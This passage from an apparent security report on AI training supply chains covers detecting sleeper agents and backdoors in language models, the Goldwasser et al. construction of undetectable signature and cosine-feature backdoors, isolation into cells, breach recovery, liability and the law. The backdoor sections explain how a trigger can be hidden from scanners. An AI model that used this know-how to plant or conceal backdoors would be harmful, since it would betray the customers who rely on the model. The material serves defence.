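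*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The method compares their meaning with that of known safe answers and adds control questions. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a multi-year US intelligence research programme on these problems, describes detection and removal as still difficult and recommends several overlapping defences.

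### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may never solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for judging loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The researchers ask whether the bank could discover this backdoor.

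"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier it trains for a bank if the bank can only test the model's answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptography requires the same assumption. The firm adds a component that treats part of each loan application as a digital signature and changes the decision when the signature is valid. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so no feasible amount of testing will find an application that triggers the backdoor. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. The method is not designed to hide the component itself, so an engineer who inspected the architecture might notice it.

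They also prove a stronger result for a much simpler kind of model, in which the bank can examine every weight and all the training data and still find nothing. The model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the application. The program draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training, and training then sets only the weights wᵢ. The firm draws the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every gᵢ·x by about a half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

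The firm otherwise runs the agreed program correctly on the agreed data. To tell the firm's numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. The proof assumes that no efficient method exists for solving this problem, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

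If these assumptions hold, no practical scanner can distinguish every backdoored model from every clean one. The theorems do not show that real backdoors in language models are undetectable. The stronger result covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and the researchers left open whether its backdoor could survive further training. They also showed how to modify any network so that further training does not change it. This would preserve the signature backdoor, but an engineer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

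Customers can also use defences that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. They can add random noise to many copies of an input and average the model's answers, which cancels any secret change to the input that is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Verified training also works, but only if the customer controls the random numbers used in training. If the provider chose them, an exact replay of the training would reproduce the backdoor.

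### Which check catches which attack

The costs in the last row come from single studies, so they are only a rough guide.

| Attack | Signature | Attested record | Replay | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model after training | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the auditor also checks the delivered file | May find a backdoor |
| Someone changes the job's code or settings | Misses it | Catches it if the hashes differ from the approved versions | Catches it if the sample includes an altered segment | May find a backdoor |
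| The data or base model was already poisoned | Misses it | Misses it, but helps to trace affected models later | Misses it | May find a backdoor |
| The approved architecture contains a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Uncertain, so engineers should inspect the architecture |
| The provider chooses biased random numbers | Misses it | Misses it unless the customer set the seed | Misses it unless the customer set the seed | Cannot find the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe |
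| Cost | Very low | Training took 11% to 24% longer on one server with confidential computing | Training took 13% to 50% longer, plus the audit | No change to training, but a separate scan of each model |

The insurer could sign its model and choose its own random seed at almost no cost. It could also afford a much stronger replay than a frontier laboratory could, because its fine-tuning job is short enough for a second provider to repeat in full for about the price of the original. The insurer would then not have to rely on a 23% chance. Nobody could replay the base model's training unless its developer had published the training data and made every step repeatable, as Gensyn did. For most base models, the insurer has to rely on the publisher's signature, an inspection of the architecture and a scanner that misses some backdoors.

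## Limiting the damage of a breach

Some attackers will get past every boundary and check. A provider can decide in advance how many customers such an attacker could reach, and can prepare for recovery.

### Dividing customers into cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of its customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. On a training platform, each cell would have its own machines, storage, orchestrator and credentials, and a simple program called a router would send each customer's requests to the right cell. AWS also encourages a separate cloud account for each cell, which limits what an attacker can reach with stolen credentials. KernelTalks' *Cell-Based Architecture on AWS Part 1* points out that this leaves more accounts to manage and pay for.

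AWS wrote its guidance for accidents, such as a faulty software update. An attacker is harder to contain, because they will look for anything the cells have in common. A platform might use one store of container images, one monitoring system or one administrator key for all its cells. A rough estimate of the number of customers a breach reaches is

E = N/k + p(N − N/k),

where N customers are in k equal cells and p is the chance that the breach crosses to all the others. The table shows E for a platform with 10,000 customers.

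| Number of cells | p = 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 298 | 1,180 |
| 500 | 20 | 120 | 1,018 |

With 50 cells that share nothing, a breach reaches 200 customers. If a shared key gives the attacker a 10% chance of reaching the other cells, the average rises to 1,180 customers. Creating ten times as many cells would hardly help, but cutting that chance to 1% would lower the average to 298.

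The formula assumes that cells are the same size and that an attacker who enters one reaches everyone in it, then either all the other cells or none. It also treats p as independent of the number of cells, although a provider with 500 cells would probably rely more on shared tools. A real attacker could open accounts in several cells or pick the one with the most valuable customers. The average alone is misleading because, at p = 0.1, nine breaches in ten reach 200 customers and one in ten reaches all 10,000. Providers don't publish the data outsiders would need to estimate p.

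In at least one case p was close to 1. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key could sign login tokens for consumer accounts, and because of a flaw, Microsoft's business email accepted those tokens too. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group could have opened essentially any account on the service. It apparently held back to avoid detection.

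The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after replacing them manually contributed to a major outage. The board recommends replacing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, and using separate keys for each customer where possible. Separate keys for each cell would also help, unless the provider stored them all in one place.

Dividing a training platform into cells limits the size of jobs and can waste capacity. If a provider divided 10,000 AI processors into 50 equal cells, no job could use more than 200, because each job has to fit in one cell. Idle processors in one cell also can't run jobs queued in another. AWS suggests giving very large customers their own cell, which some will gladly pay for. A customer like the insurer would probably share a cell with many others.

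### Releasing updates in stages

Cells also let a provider try an update on a few customers before releasing it to the rest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, skipped this step for one change on 5 December 2025 while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in popular web software. It released the main protection gradually, but switched off an internal testing tool through a system that updated every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). This triggered an old bug, which for 25 minutes affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

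Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. A ten-minute trial on a few servers would therefore probably have prevented most of the damage, if those servers had the settings that exposed the bug.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors appear. For one of its services, free customers get changes first and the most critical customers get them more slowly, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*. That order makes sense for ordinary updates, but with a security fix it could leave the most critical customers exposed the longest. Safer procedures can also introduce faults. Cloudflare (2026) traces a February 2026 outage to software meant to replace a risky manual task.

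A provider can shorten the delay by updating more cells at each stage. With 50 cells, updating one an hour would leave the last waiting 49 hours, but starting with one and doubling the number each hour would cut that wait to five. Much longer delays are common on training platforms. Nanos and colleagues could still exploit NVIDIAScape at several providers at least nine months after Nvidia fixed it, so a few hours of testing would have added little to that delay. Some fixes also require a restart, which a provider may put off to avoid interrupting long training jobs.

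Staged release is less effective against a malicious update, because monitoring detects errors and a well-made backdoor causes none. Delaying the update can still help if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. In both of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, the malicious releases were on PyPI for less than two hours, so a platform that held ordinary updates for a day would have avoided them. It could install urgent security fixes sooner, after checking them more carefully.

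### Recovering from a breach

A provider that finds an intruder in its training systems should work in roughly this order:

1. **Stop the affected jobs.** Malicious code in a running job can request new tokens and overwrite checkpoints. The provider should pause the machines before deleting anything, because some evidence may exist only in their memory or inside a container.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Staff should copy them to an account the intruder cannot reach. Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when the attackers stole its key.
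3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes service accounts, tokens that other systems have saved, and any accounts the intruder created. Fireworks replaced its affected service accounts and blocked the attackers from creating new credentials, as 杨 reports.
4. **Find the last trusted checkpoint.** It must predate the intrusion and match a fingerprint stored outside the job's reach.
5. **Rebuild the machines.** The provider should reinstall the operating system and firmware from clean copies, including the software on network cards.
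6. **Restore or retrain the model.** The new job should use reviewed code, clean data and new credentials. If the attacker had altered the base model or architecture, the engineers must replace that too.
7. **Withdraw derived models.** These include adapters, merged and compressed versions, and models trained on the suspect model's outputs.
8. **Tell customers what happened.** They need to know which jobs and files the intruder could reach, for how long, and what remains uncertain.

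The provider should send customers a short warning as soon as it knows which of their keys it may have exposed. Only the customers can replace keys to their own systems, and an intruder may use those keys within hours. If copying the logs would take a long time, the provider should revoke the stolen credentials while the copying continues.

Choosing which checkpoint to restore depends on knowing when the intrusion began, and early estimates are often wrong. Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the attackers had first accessed its data on 21 June 2023, but logs examined later showed access on 6 June. The same correction during pretraining would make another 15 days of checkpoints suspect. Repeating those days on 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each would cost about $11 million, though engineers might be able to keep some of the work by replaying segments to check them. The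 insurer could simply repeat its whole job.

People can also mistake real warnings for spam, as some victims of the Microsoft breach did. Congressman Don Bacon suspected that an email telling him to change his password was fraudulent. He changed it anyway, without using the link, and learned about the breach from the FBI a month later. The insurer and its provider could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a contact and a way to verify warnings.

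Correcting a breach report promptly also matters. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the attackers got its key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, but did not correct it until March 2024. Until then, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

### Why a model is harder to recall than a key

If systems check at each use whether a key is still valid, the issuer can cancel the key and make every copy useless, including stolen ones. Cancelling a key can require other repairs too. Microsoft also had to clear saved data in other systems and update software that accepted the wrong kind of key, but it finished the main repairs in about ten days.

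If a publisher removes a model from Hugging Face, downloaded copies keep working, and so do the products built on them. The publisher may not know who has those copies. Derived models have different fingerprints from the original, so a search for the original file will miss them, and many developers don't record which model they started from. The publisher can switch off a model only if customers use it through the publisher's own servers.

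Replacing a model also takes longer than replacing a leaked key. A new key works exactly as the old one did, but a retrained model gives slightly different answers, so each customer has to test it again and may need to retrain an adapter made for the old one. Replacing a key takes so little effort that a company can do it without proof of misuse. The company will hesitate to replace a model on suspicion alone, and the evidence of tampering may never become conclusive.

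Developers can prepare for a breach by recording which model each release was built from, keeping an older trusted version ready to run, and collecting contact details from companies that use their models. Publishers of open models can make registration optional and still reach the users who most want to hear about problems.

### Who is responsible

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are generally responsible for securing their buildings, machines and services, while their customers are responsible for securing their own code, data, accounts and settings. The companies' 2025 documentation differs more on who has to install updates.

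| Platform | Provider's part | What the customer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | Maintains the machines that run training jobs | Update its own container images, and restart long-running notebook machines to get updates |
| Google Vertex AI | Maintains the machines and publishes corrected versions of its ready-made images | Move jobs to the corrected versions, and update its own images |
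| Azure Machine Learning | Maintains the service and publishes new machine images, usually monthly | Recreate long-lived machines and let clusters shut down idle machines, so that new ones use the latest image |

This division leaves responsibility unclear when a provider's defaults expose a customer. If the insurer accepts a broad default identity for its jobs, the provider can blame the insurer for accepting it, but the insurer can argue with some justification that the provider chose the default.

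Each additional supplier divides responsibility further. In its guidance on cells, AWS says that customers are responsible for the resilience of what they build on its cloud. If the insurer buys training from a smaller company that rents machines from AWS, the smaller company is AWS's customer and decides whether to use cells, so the insurer has to ask that company about them, not AWS.

The three companies' standard contracts have generally capped their liability at about a year's fees for the service. A fine-tuning job may cost a few hundred dollars, while a model that approves fraudulent claims could cost the insurer millions. A company responsible for a fault may therefore pay only a small part of the resulting loss.

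The CSRB argues that cloud companies should take more responsibility for limiting the damage of a breach. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs, which few other victims had. The board recommends that providers supply logs of all access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

### What the law requires in December 2026

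No single law covers tampering with a training job. The main rules each apply to different companies and events.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | A significant incident | National authorities, and customers where appropriate |
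| DORA, the EU's rules on financial firms' technology | Banks, most insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | Financial regulators, and clients if it affects their financial interests |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on US stock markets | An incident that matters to investors | The public |
| US state breach laws | Most businesses that hold personal data | Exposure of listed kinds of personal data | The people affected, and often state officials |

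The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives the text of the developer's duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity for such a model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies even if the developer rents the machines. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The insurer would not fall under this article because its fine-tuning would be far too small.

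SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a serious incident under the Act as one that involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An unused backdoor would probably not count. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accept a broader duty to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. These reports go to the AI Office, not to the companies that use the model. The Act's security rules for high-risk systems, which mention poisoned data and models, were not yet in force in December 2026.

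NIS2 comes closer to covering a compromised training platform. Its detailed rules for cloud companies treat malicious damage to the integrity of customers' data as a significant incident, even if the data are not personal. An altered checkpoint could qualify. The provider must warn its national authority within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. It must also tell customers, "where appropriate", if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. A provider might argue that an altered model did not harm the service, because it kept running normally. NIS2 is a directive, so the exact duties depend on each country's law.

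DORA, which has applied since January 2025, gives an EU insurer more leverage. The insurer remains fully responsible for work it outsources, but its contract must oblige the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. EU regulators also directly supervise the most important technology suppliers, and their first list, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

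The United States still has no general requirement to report such attacks to the federal government. A law covering critical infrastructure will require reports within 72 hours, but its final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Under California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, a change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

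Suppose the insurer trains a model on invented letters that contain no personal data, using a privately owned American platform. An intruder adds a backdoor to the weights and copies nothing. State breach laws would not apply, the platform has no public investors to inform, and nobody has yet suffered harm. Unless the contract requires it, the platform would probably have no specific legal duty to tell the insurer. If the platform served customers in the EU, it might have to inform an authority there, but the insurer might still hear nothing.

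Customers may also never learn about a flaw that a provider has fixed. CSRB notes that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws that require no action from customers, and recommends that they disclose all of them. The insurer's contract should require prompt notice of any unauthorised access to the machines, code, settings or weights used in its jobs, even if the intruder saw no personal data.

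### One supplier or several

A company that depends on one training supplier has to stop work when that supplier fails or suffers a breach. A company with two suppliers can move its jobs from one to the other, compare their results and negotiate harder over security. DORA also requires financial firms to consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier.

But more suppliers mean more places where the insurer's data can be stolen. If each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, three suppliers that each hold all the insurer's letters have a 14% chance of at least one. The chance that all three suffer a breach in the same year is only about one in 8,000, so using three suppliers greatly improves continuity but makes the letters less secure. Dividing the letters between the suppliers would limit the loss from a single breach, but no supplier could then train on the full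 collection.

These figures assume that the suppliers fail independently, but two training companies may rent machines from the same cloud or use the same monitoring service. Customers rarely know every subcontractor. At Fireworks, the second breach came through an outside cloud company. If a customer's backup supplier had used the same cloud company, both suppliers might have been exposed at once.

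The best arrangement for the insurer is probably one main supplier and a tested standby that holds no data or working keys. The insurer would keep its code, clean data and trusted checkpoints in storage it controls, and give the standby access only when switching to it. A business that can't tolerate a day's interruption would need two active suppliers and would have to accept the extra exposure.

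David recommends limiting what each supplier's key can open and which networks can use it, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising how to cut suppliers off quickly. A rehearsal would show the insurer whether it knows where all its keys are and whether its products keep working after it cancels those keys.
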